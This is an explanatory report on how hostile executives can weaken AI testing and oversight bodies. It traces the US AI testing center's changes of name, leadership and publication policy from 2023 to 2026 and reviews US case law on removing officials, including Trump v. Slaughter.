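# How to design AI oversight bodies that survive hostile political leadership

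## How a hostile executive can disable an oversight body

An AI oversight body is a public body that tests advanced AI systems, investigates what goes wrong with them or reports on their risks. Some can also give orders to the companies that build these systems. Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since set up similar organizations (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). These bodies are usually part of a ministry or department, so their staff answer to politicians, who can change with an election.

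A hostile executive is a president, minister or government that wants to weaken, silence or abolish an oversight body. The hostility can come from any political party. One government may think the body is holding back a valuable industry, another may think it is too friendly to that industry, and a third may have disliked its last report.

### What the bodies do, and why their powers matter

The core of the work is testing AI models, often before their release, to find out what harm they could do or help someone else do. Britain's AI Security Institute studies, among other questions, how far AI systems can assist with cyber attacks, how well their safeguards hold up and whether they can evade human control. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it also briefs policymakers. The US AI center, a small Commerce Department unit known since autumn 2026 as CAISSI, evaluates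 models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks under voluntary agreements with developers, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, a web page of its parent agency, NIST. The British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it depends on the laboratories' goodwill.

Other bodies, such as the European Union's AI Office, can give orders. The office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the office may request information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and ask for a model's withdrawal or recall. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that access can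 extend to source code and that a company that refuses it faces a fine. A licensing body would have more power, since no developer could release a model without its permission. An investigative body works after an accident, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does with plane crashes.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a majority of the US Supreme Court held that the president must be free to dismiss officials who wield executive power. The majority did not fully define that power, but said that an agency exercises it when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) gives the examples of issuing binding rules for companies, deciding cases against them in-house, and suing in federal court. The Court also acknowledged that not every office Congress creates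 carries executive power.

An American body that licenses models or fines developers would very probably fall under the rule. One that only tests models and publishes the results has a better argument for protecting its head from removal, although the Court left the boundary for a later case. An oversight body that is given more power over companies therefore tends to lose legal protection against the president.

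### Legal and budget terms

A legislature creates a statutory body by passing an act. A president can create a discretionary body by executive order, or an official such as a commerce secretary can decide to set one up. The difference matters most when a leader wants to abolish the body. *President Trump’s Campaign of ‘Structural Deregulation’*, by the law professors Freeman and Jacobs (2025), says that a president may have some power to reorganize departments but is not allowed to unilaterally abolish an agency that Congress has established. A discretionary body lacks this protection because a later order can undo the one that created it.

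American law divides senior officials into principal and inferior officers. Principal officers answer directly to the president, who appoints them with the Senate's consent. Inferior officers work under someone below the president, and Congress may let a department head appoint them. The chief of a testing unit several layers down in a department would probably be an inferior officer, or perhaps an ordinary employee.

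For-cause protection is a law that lets the executive dismiss an official only for stated faults, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". *Slaughter* struck it down for the members of one powerful commission and did not settle whether inferior officers can keep it. Even where their protection survives, it may be weaker than it looks. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the president can get around it by telling the agency head to remove the subordinate, and the agency head, who has no protection, would rather comply than be dismissed too.

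An acting official performs the duties of a vacant post without having been appointed to it. A quorum is the number of members a board must have in office or present before it can act.

Funding an agency takes three steps. An authorization is a law that permits spending on a purpose, sometimes up to a stated sum. An appropriation is a separate law that provides the money. In apportionment, the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget, releases that money to the agency, usually in instalments. If Congress authorizes $50 million a year for a testing body and appropriates $20 million, but the budget office releases only $2 million by the spring, the body's director can plan on only $2 million. Apportionments legally bind the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Reporting on Apportionments* describes a 2025 dispute in which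 Congress's auditors insisted on this point. When the executive refuses or delays spending that the legislature has approved, it is called impoundment.

An American agency also cannot fund itself with fees from the companies it tests unless a statute lets it keep them. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Power Over Appropriations* notes that agencies must generally pay the money they receive into the Treasury, which keeps them dependent on Congress.

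### The methods

Nine methods cover most of what a hostile executive can do. The last column lists obstacles under US law, several of which have proved weak.

| Method | How it works | What can stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the head | The president or minister removes the person in charge, and the successor draws the lesson | For-cause protection, where courts still uphold it |
| Leave the post empty | The executive nominates nobody, so an acting official minds the office or a board falls below its quorum | Time limits on acting officials |
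| Withhold money | The budget office releases appropriated funds late, in part or never | The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 |
| Remove staff | Managers lay people off, reassign them to unrelated work or press them to resign | Civil service law |
| Stop publication | An official holds reports back or sends them through political clearance | A statutory duty to publish |
| Move or absorb the body | The executive places it under leaders who have other priorities | A statute that fixes where it sits |
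| Change the mission | New instructions, often with a new name, turn the same staff to different work | Duties spelled out in statute |
| Fill it with loyalists | People chosen for their allegiance take the senior posts | Senate confirmation and required qualifications |
| Abolish it | The executive closes the body | For a statutory body, the need for an act of Congress |

Abolition is the most visible method and, for a statutory body, the hardest to carry out lawfully. Most of the others leave the body in place but weaken its ability to work. Freeman and Jacobs named this approach in their earlier article, *Structural Deregulation* (2021), and distinguished it from ordinary deregulation. A government that repeals a safety rule must normally give public notice and defend its reasons in court, and a successor can restore the rule by the same route. Leaving posts unfilled or reassigning experts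 involves few such hurdles. The main US statute on agency procedure exempts matters of "agency management or personnel" from its rulemaking requirements, and courts generally treat the president as outside the statute. *Structural Deregulation* also describes burying an agency in busywork and damaging its reputation, two tactics that are not in the table. Its examples go back to Richard Nixon's impoundments and Ronald Reagan's budget cuts, and it says that a president of any party could use the same tools.

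In the first weeks of Donald Trump's second term, in early 2025, his administration used nearly every method of disabling an oversight body at once. The president dismissed members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and both bodies lost the quorum they needed for most of their formal work. Legislators write quorum rules to stop a few members from acting alone, but here the rules let the president halt that work by firing members. About 65,000 federal employees reportedly accepted an offer to resign in return for several months' pay. The administration folded the foreign aid agency, USAID, into the State Department and reportedly planned to keep about 290 of its 10,000 staff. Judges temporarily blocked some of these measures in response to lawsuits, but Freeman and Jacobs doubted that even successful cases would repair the damage. A court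 can order an agency to take back an employee, but it can't bring back a team whose members have found other jobs.

The table is easy to misuse because the same act can be hostile in one case and routine in another. In July 2026 the British government scrapped its technology ministry and moved responsibility for the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* presents the move as a way to bring AI strategy closer to the center of power, and it may well leave the institute stronger. On an organization chart, the move looks much like what happened to USAID. The institute's staff list, budget and output of published reports a year later are better evidence of intent than the move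 itself.

It is just as hard to tell from outside whether a change of mission has disabled an oversight body, because that depends on what work the staff stop doing. When the Commerce Department renamed the US AI center in June 2025, it shifted its focus toward the potential of commercial AI but kept safety evaluation among its tasks, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

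Filling a body with loyalists may be the most damaging method, because the body keeps issuing findings that outsiders may still believe. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* reports that some of the president's nominees for inspector general, the auditor inside a US agency, had openly partisan backgrounds, and some had earlier ties to the agency heads they would oversee.

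### Four measures of survival

It follows that "did the body survive?" is too coarse a question. Four measures do better.

Legal existence means the body still exists in law. Working capacity means it has the people, money, access and authority to do its job. Candor is its freedom to reach findings and report them. Recoverability is how easily a later government could restore what the body has lost.

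A hostile executive can disable an oversight body without dismissing its staff or cutting its budget. In a hypothetical case, a statute establishes a Model Testing Office with 80 staff and a budget of $40 million. A new minister who regards the office as a nuisance leaves both intact, but issues a two-line instruction that every report must pass through the ministry's communications team before release. In March, the testers discover that a popular model will guide an untrained person through shutting down a hospital's computer network. They submit a draft report, and the communications team asks for clarifications in April and again in June. In September, the ministry publishes a single page stating that the office has completed its evaluation and is in constructive dialogue with the developer.

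Anyone checking the statute book, payroll or budget that autumn would find nothing wrong with the office. It still legally exists and can still do its work, but it no longer reports candidly. The damage is easy to reverse at first, since the next minister need only withdraw the instruction. Reversing it gets harder each year as good testers tire of writing reports that are shelved and leave, and as developers learn that a bad result has no consequences. The US AI center came close to this position in 2026, when it kept its $10 million allocation but stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported.

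The measures can diverge in other ways too. A board one member short of its quorum may have its full staff and budget and still be unable to decide anything. If one president closes a discretionary body, the next can reopen it with a signature, so on paper it is highly recoverable, but rehiring its specialists at government salaries may take years.

Hostile executives also differ in whether they need the oversight body to stay competent. *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (Bednar 2025) argues that a president can get things done through an agency only with both the power to direct it and an agency competent enough to carry out the direction. An executive who wants to use an oversight body, for instance to embarrass foreign AI developers, therefore has a reason to keep its testers and will try to make its reports less candid, while one who wants no oversight at all has no such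 reason to keep them.

### What insulation costs

Full protection against these tactics would also shield an oversight body when the executive was right to oppose it. Such protection could include a head whom nobody can dismiss, a budget that renews automatically and reports that no official can alter or block.

An oversight body might itself be wrong. AI changes quickly, and a director with a long fixed term could keep using tests that no longer measured anything useful. The body might also fall under the influence of the industry it watches. A body that depends on developers' goodwill for access has a motive not to offend them, and much of the necessary expertise is in the companies; senior figures at the British institute came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This doesn't show that the institute has been lenient, but if a body of this kind did become lenient, its protections against a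 hostile executive would also obstruct a government elected to make it stricter.

The majority in *Slaughter* reasoned that officials answer to the public only through a president who can dismiss them. This point has force even for those who reject the constitutional theory. How much risk to accept from AI, and in exchange for what benefits, is partly a question of values, on which testers have no special authority.

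Freeman and Jacobs reply that a new president already has many lawful ways to change an agency's course, including nearly 4,000 political appointments, the choice of who chairs the independent commissions, and the right to pause and reconsider pending rules. A president who wants more can ask Congress. Freeman and Jacobs object to an executive who hollows out an agency that elected representatives created by law, without asking them. This argument has real weight for a statutory body but much less for a discretionary one, since no legislature voted for it.

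How much control an elected government loses also depends on which part of the body the law protects. If a statute requires the testers to publish their results on a fixed date, the government can still dispute or ignore them, and voters can judge it for doing so. But if it lets a director whom no one can dismiss ban models, the government no longer decides whether a model is banned.

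## The US government's AI testing center, 2023 to 2026

The US AI center has worked under two presidents of opposing parties, making it the main test so far of how an AI oversight body fares when political leadership changes. Joe Biden's administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an AI safety summit in Britain. Congress did not pass a law creating it. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that develops measurements and standards. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024, and its initial budget was $10 million.

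The institute depended on cooperation from the start. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, according to ABC News. NIST's publications from this period include draft guidelines for developers and two reports on pre-release model tests that the institute ran with its British counterpart.

### Surviving the change of president

Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025. No statute required the institute to exist, so the new administration could have closed it almost as quickly. Instead, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a slide presentation that month, NIST (2025) described the center as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI systems and confirmed it would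 stay inside NIST.

The center dropped the word "safety" from its name and also changed its mission. NIST's page about the center still lists safety evaluations among its tasks, but with a focus on "demonstrable risks". The center also assesses foreign AI systems for backdoors and hostile influence, and is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This last task fits badly with the rest, because the office that looks for dangers in American models must also help defend their makers against foreign regulation.

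Even so, the center kept working. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, issued guidance on the statistics of AI testing and agreed to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI products. In January 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The record to that point suggests that a discretionary body can outlast a change of party if the new government finds a use for it, but later events in 2026 show that the center had little other protection.

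### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct the center, but he lasted only four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, instead said that the White House intervened, partly because of the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked Burns to resign and that the White House had only just realized he had worked for Anthropic.

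There was a reasonable concern about a conflict of interest, since Burns would have overseen tests of models from Anthropic, his former employer. But the government could have kept him out of Anthropic's evaluations, and Commerce did not give the conflict as its reason. With for-cause protection, Burns could have demanded that the department name a fault. His post had no such protection, so the department could say it was going in a different direction without explaining further.

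His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Mitchell (2026), in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, reported on July 20 that Fall had resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but gave no explanation, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, later wrote to the department asking it to justify the ousting of both men. But his letter also said that Fall had resigned (Khanna, 2026), and there is little evidence that anyone forced him out.

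NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became the center's acting director while continuing to run NIST. In November the center still had no permanent head. Raman's appointment avoided a gap in formal authority, but the center needs to argue its case at the White House, and it had only a part-time leader.

### The agreements and the halt on publication

On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that would let the center test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Later that month, Transformer reported, the department removed the section describing these agreements from its website without giving a reason. Outsiders lost an official account of what the companies had agreed to, but the removal doesn't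 show that the agreements ended. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that it was still testing the most advanced ("frontier") models.

The halt on publication came in June. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, which set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government access to models up to 30 days before wider release. According to a June 26 letter from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and the NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers (Budd, 2026).

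A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the center to stop publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's summary of that report named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Cairncross works in the White House, not at Commerce. People familiar with the matter also told the Journal that some officials believed the order assigned a new group to do work the center was already doing.

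There is a case for secrecy, since a detailed report on how well a model breaks into computer networks could help an attacker choose a tool. Budd accepted the administration's security aims and asked only that it allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that open results help other researchers and that the center's reports had warned businesses about weaknesses in Chinese models. Budd is a Republican senator and wrote this within three weeks of the news, which suggests that the center had support beyond the president's opponents.

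The center also continued to publish some assessments. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on July 17, nine days after the center had finished the work. The fairly detailed assessment found that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release, and that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the British institute, followed on July 23 and covered another Chinese model. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

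So the center could still publish findings on Chinese models, though perhaps not on every topic. In his own AI Action Plan, Trump had told it to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna complained in August that such findings no longer appeared. The key findings on GLM-5.2 cover its capabilities, safeguards and security, but not censorship.

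The June instruction's effect on public knowledge of American models is harder to establish. The two model assessments identifiable on NIST's list between the 2025 renaming and the halt are both of DeepSeek's models, with American systems used for comparison. Public reporting devoted to American models may therefore have dwindled well before the halt, as part of the change of mission, in which case the June instruction stopped little of it.

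### Mythos and Fable

Events that same month showed how much the center's tests mattered. Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities. In the second week of June, the government barred foreigners from using Fable 5, a step that the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. The Commerce Department formally imposed the ban as an export control, a restriction on supplying technology to foreigners. The testing center is part of that department, so one might expect it to have been central to the decision.

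By Transformer's account, the center played a peripheral role. Fall received a briefing on the model's capabilities, and the center seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline. But the outcome came from a contest among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Politico's list of seven officials in the first discussions of Mythos, which Transformer reproduced, includes no one from the center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday.

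The center had no more say in lifting the restriction than in imposing it. Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Wiles did not usually deal with AI policy, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that she was receptive to Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector and helped reopen talks with the company. The center also had little part in the government's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

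According to Johnson's more favorable article, the White House had come to treat the center's work as a key way to judge which models were a real step up in capability. The two accounts are compatible, since officials may have used the center to measure models but left it out of the decision about what to do with them.

Elected leaders have good reason to keep the choice of whether to cut off foreign users of an American product, because it involves trade, diplomacy and banking as well as cyber risk. But news of the publication halt came out in the same week as the ban, and outsiders had no official test report to help them judge whether officials had followed the evidence, ignored it or gone beyond it.

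Developers' safety reports give another indication of influence. Transformer found that the reports for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the American center. The center may have passed its findings on privately, so this is weak evidence about the quality of its testing, but it suggests that the center got less public credit for whatever it found.

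### Money and staff

Published figures for the center's budget differ depending on what they include. Congress provided $10 million for the year. The center also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Transformer's figure of about $15 million includes the appropriation and half the loan.

The same choice explains why two comparisons with Britain seem to conflict. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million and put the center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer counted the $15 million and said the British institute had almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

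On paper, the center had more money to spend in 2026 than in its first year. But the loan is temporary, and the appropriation only matches the initial 2024 budget, although models have become far more capable since. Political hostility does not explain the low appropriation well, because funding was also low under Biden and Trump's science adviser supported more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to write the center into law, said it needs close to $100 million a year. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to increase the center's funding.

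The British institute has more than three times the center's staff, which suggests that the center employs dozens of people. The publication Transformer described the staff's expertise as among the strongest in Washington. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions, was still head of AI safety in July. By November the Associated Press was reporting departures, without saying how many. In a unit this small, losing five or six specialists could end a whole line of testing.

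### Toward the White House

In autumn 2026, as part of a wider change in terminology, the center received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that an executive order had directed the whole executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The opening statement of the center's mission kept its 2025 wording, with "SI" in place of "AI". Unlike the first renaming, this one is not evidence of the center's standing.

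A change in who supervised the center's staff mattered more. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. An invitation in about April would predate the halt on publication and would explain how an official outside Commerce came to give the center instructions.

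The Associated Press followed with a report on November 8. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

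Outsiders have little to contest because the arrangement was informal. It produced no reorganization plan for Congress to examine and no order for a court to review. The center can officially remain part of the Commerce Department while its staff take direction from elsewhere.

The administration's explanation still deserves weight. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. The Mythos affair supports this, because the people making the decisions were in or around the White House and the testers were mostly elsewhere. Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The chief technology officer of Britain's testing institute also advises the prime minister, which few would consider a sign that the institute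 is weak.

Being close to power can make a testing body more influential but less candid. The case for the move would be stronger if the White House had also promised to publish. Its recent conduct suggests it is not inclined to do so. CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it had finalized in August.

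The center has nevertheless continued its technical work. By December 5, NIST's news list included new practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI systems. It also included a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. The draft is open for comment until February 22, 2027. These documents contain guidance for others on testing models, but not the results of the center's own tests.

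### The center on the four measures

The center has survived a change of president and two name changes. Congress still has not passed a law establishing it, although pending bills would do so, and a commerce secretary could close it without congressional approval.

**The center's working capacity is limited.** It can run serious tests and its budget has not collapsed, but it has a part-time acting head, has lost some staff, and relies on companies' consent. Most of these would be problems under a friendly government too. The clearest damage political leaders did to its capacity was removing Burns.

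The center's candor was badly damaged. White House officials decided what it could publish, and it kept releasing reports on Chinese models while its findings on American ones went unpublished. This pattern fits an executive that wants a competent testing unit for its own purposes, a motive one would expect from Bednar's work on presidential control, but it would also fit a sincere concern about security. Readers outside government can't tell which explanation is right, because the evidence that would settle it is in the unpublished assessments.

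**The center itself could recover well, but its withheld findings would lose much of their value.** A future commerce secretary could appoint a permanent director, restore the web page and permit publication within weeks, all without Congress. Replacing specialists would take longer. The withheld findings, however, go out of date quickly. By the center's measurements, GLM-5.2, which anyone could download in June 2026, had about the same overall capability as a leading American model released the previous December. If a report on a dangerous model is withheld for two years, it will be of little use to anyone deciding whether to rely on that model.

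## Protection against dismissal after Trump v. Slaughter

No law required the Commerce Department to give a reason when it dropped Collin Burns after four days as director of the US AI center. By contrast, when Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railroads, it gave the five members for-cause protection against dismissal. Dozens of agencies later adopted the same arrangement. Until recently, anyone drafting a law for an AI regulator would probably have included it too.

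### How the protection worked

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, is a typical case. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Members serve seven-year terms that end in different years. About three terms end during a four-year presidency, so a new president eventually gets a majority but has to wait for it. Supporters of the 1914 law that created the FTC wanted its policy to stay continuous from one president to the next.

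The other safeguards, such as party limits and fixed terms, depended on for-cause protection. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling, pointed out that a president who can fire members at will can evade the party limit by dismissing those from the other party, and can cut any fixed term short.

Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in the same case that the statutes establishing the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Election Commission contain no for-cause clause, yet both bodies kept their independence in practice. Presidents' restraint seems to have provided some of the protection that lawyers attributed to the wording of statutes, and a body facing a hostile executive cannot count on that restraint.

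### From Myers to Collins

The Constitution does not mention dismissing officials, except by impeachment. The leading early case, *Myers v. United States* (1926), began when President Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. Myers sued for back pay and lost. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that a president who must see that the laws are faithfully executed must be able to remove the people who execute them. The 1876 law did not limit the reasons for dismissal, and judges have argued ever since about how far Taft's reasoning extends beyond laws that require the Senate's consent.

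Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court took a different view of the FTC. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, in a one-line letter that named no fault. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his pay. The justices unanimously ruled for the estate. They said the FTC acted partly as an aid to Congress and partly to the courts, and so exercised "no part of the executive power". They added that nobody who serves at another's pleasure can be relied on to stay independent of that person. Congress took the ruling as permission and created one independent agency after another.

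Later justices kept the result but abandoned the reasoning. *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) upheld protection against dismissal for a new kind of official, an independent counsel who investigated and prosecuted senior officials, because the restriction did not stop the president from carrying out his constitutional duties. The Court also conceded in a footnote that the FTC's powers, even those of 1935, would now count as executive to some degree, which undercut the main argument for protecting its commissioners.

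The Court's retreat began in 2010 with *Free Enterprise Fund*, which concerned a board that oversees auditors. Only the SEC could dismiss the board's members, and only for cause, while the SEC's own commissioners were understood to have the same protection. The Court struck down this double layer. In *Seila Law* (2020), it struck down protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. By then, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Court recognized only two exceptions to the president's power to dismiss officials, one for expert boards without substantial executive power and one for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role.

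*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the same rule to the single director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Defenders of the director's protection argued that the agency had narrower powers than the consumer bureau. The Court replied that the breadth of an agency's authority does not determine whether Congress may limit the president's power to remove its head, and that this power matters even where the agency affects the public only indirectly. An AI testing office would also affect the public indirectly.

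### The emergency orders of 2025

Trump's dismissals in early 2025 tested the surviving exception. Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, won reinstatement in the lower courts. In May 2025 the Supreme Court suspended those orders. It reasoned that the government is harmed more when a removed officer keeps exercising executive power than a wrongly removed officer is harmed by being kept out of office. The unsigned order also exempted the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, although the case did not involve it. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) reported Justice Elena Kagan's objection that the Federal Reserve's independence rests on the same foundations as that of the other agencies.

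Rebecca Slaughter's case was harder to distinguish from *Humphrey's*. Trump had fired her and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two Democrats, in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and alleging no fault. A district judge ordered Slaughter's return, and the appeals court refused to suspend the order because *Humphrey's* had dealt with the same agency and the same words in the statute. On September 22 the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the dismissal stand for the time being (Dwyer, 2025, *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner, accepts case for December*). That December the appeals court in Washington upheld the firings of Wilcox and Harris (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit*).

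**These interim orders matter almost as much as the final ruling to anyone designing an oversight body.** *Humphrey's* was still the law, but the officials it protected were out of their jobs. Slaughter was out of office for most of the fifteen months between her dismissal and the final decision, and by the end the FTC had only two members. William Humphrey's heirs won his back pay in 1935, but that did not protect the FTC's independence during the two years it took them to win.

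### Does dismissal make officials accountable?

On June 29, 2026 the Court ruled against Slaughter, again by six to three, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's*. Chief Justice John Roberts began from the constitutional text, which gives the executive power to one president. He reasoned that because nobody can execute the laws alone, subordinates exercise the president's power, and the president can answer for their conduct only if he is free to dismiss them. Roberts used James Madison's phrase from 1789, a "chain of dependence" that runs from the lowest officers up to the president and from the president to the public. He argued that voters can't tell whom to blame if Congress splits the executive among independent boards.

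He added that an agency insulated from the president is still subject to politics. Insulation tends to increase Congress's influence, he wrote, citing a 2001 article by Kagan, who dissented in the case. He also questioned the limits of the power to protect officials. If Congress needed only a reasonable ground, he wrote, it could take over the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department.

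William Humphrey's career supports Roberts. Gorsuch describes him as a failed Senate candidate whose main qualification appears to have been loyalty to the Republican Party, with close ties to lumber interests that the FTC had investigated. The for-cause clause protected him just as it would have protected a disinterested expert. An AI commission could easily end up with a similar member, who has friends at one laboratory and grudges against another.

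The argument is weaker for a body that mainly produces information. Voters can hold a president responsible only for what they find out, and a president who can dismiss the tester controls part of what they find out. In the summer of 2026, for example, voters had no official test report to judge the export ban on Fable 5 by. For such a body, the power to dismiss may leave the public with less control over the president.

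Presidents also had some control over the old commissions. Caruso (2026) writes in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, an article for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which favors the ruling, that the commissioners had "no meaningful check on their power". Sotomayor's dissent lists several checks, including that the president named the chair, could influence policy through the budget and could dismiss a member for neglect or misconduct. The FTC's priorities shifted noticeably between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, all of which worked under the for-cause rule.

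The two sides also disagreed about history. Roberts relied on the first Congress, which in 1789 recognized the president's power to remove department heads. Sotomayor answered that members were debating whether the Senate had to agree to a dismissal and never decided whether Congress could limit the grounds for one. She pointed to an early commission on the national debt whose five members included the vice president and the chief justice, neither of whom the president could fire. Roberts thought the president could at least have removed them from the commission, though neither opinion gives an example of this happening. Sotomayor's argument is weakest on *Humphrey's*, which rested on the claim that the FTC had no executive power. She did not defend that claim, but argued that *Morrison* had given the rule a better basis.

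Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result. Congress gave independent agencies broad power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because the president did not control them. The president now does. A company out of favor might survive one agency's investigation, he wrote, then face a hostile new rule from a second agency and a prosecution for an offense that a third had just invented. Congress granted these powers by simple majority but will struggle to take them back, because a president can veto the attempt and Congress may then need two-thirds of both houses.

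Gorsuch wants the courts to respond by striking down vague grants of power. If they did, a statute that only told a commission to block "unreasonably dangerous" models would be at risk. His warning about vetoes is useful even to people who dislike that remedy. Congress has not yet created an AI regulator, so it can still decide how much power to give one on the assumption that every future president will control it.

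### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court left in place the rule that Federal Reserve governors can be fired only for cause. Trump had tried to fire Governor Lisa Cook in August 2025, after another official accused her of mortgage fraud. No president had fired a governor in the central bank's 111 years. The justices voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued. They did not decide whether the accusation was true or would justify dismissal.

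Roberts, who wrote this opinion too, relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816. Private stockholders chose all of the First Bank's directors and 20 of the Second Bank's 25. Alexander Hamilton had argued that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin such a bank's credit. Roberts concluded that the founders had deliberately kept monetary policy away from presidents, and that the Federal Reserve follows that tradition.

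The logic of the distinction is not very convincing. The Federal Reserve also supervises banks and can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks like ordinary executive power. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who was in the *Slaughter* majority, dissented in *Cook* and saw a "serious tension" between the rulings. But the distinction is the law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other bodies seeking protection may have to find a similar predecessor from the founding era.

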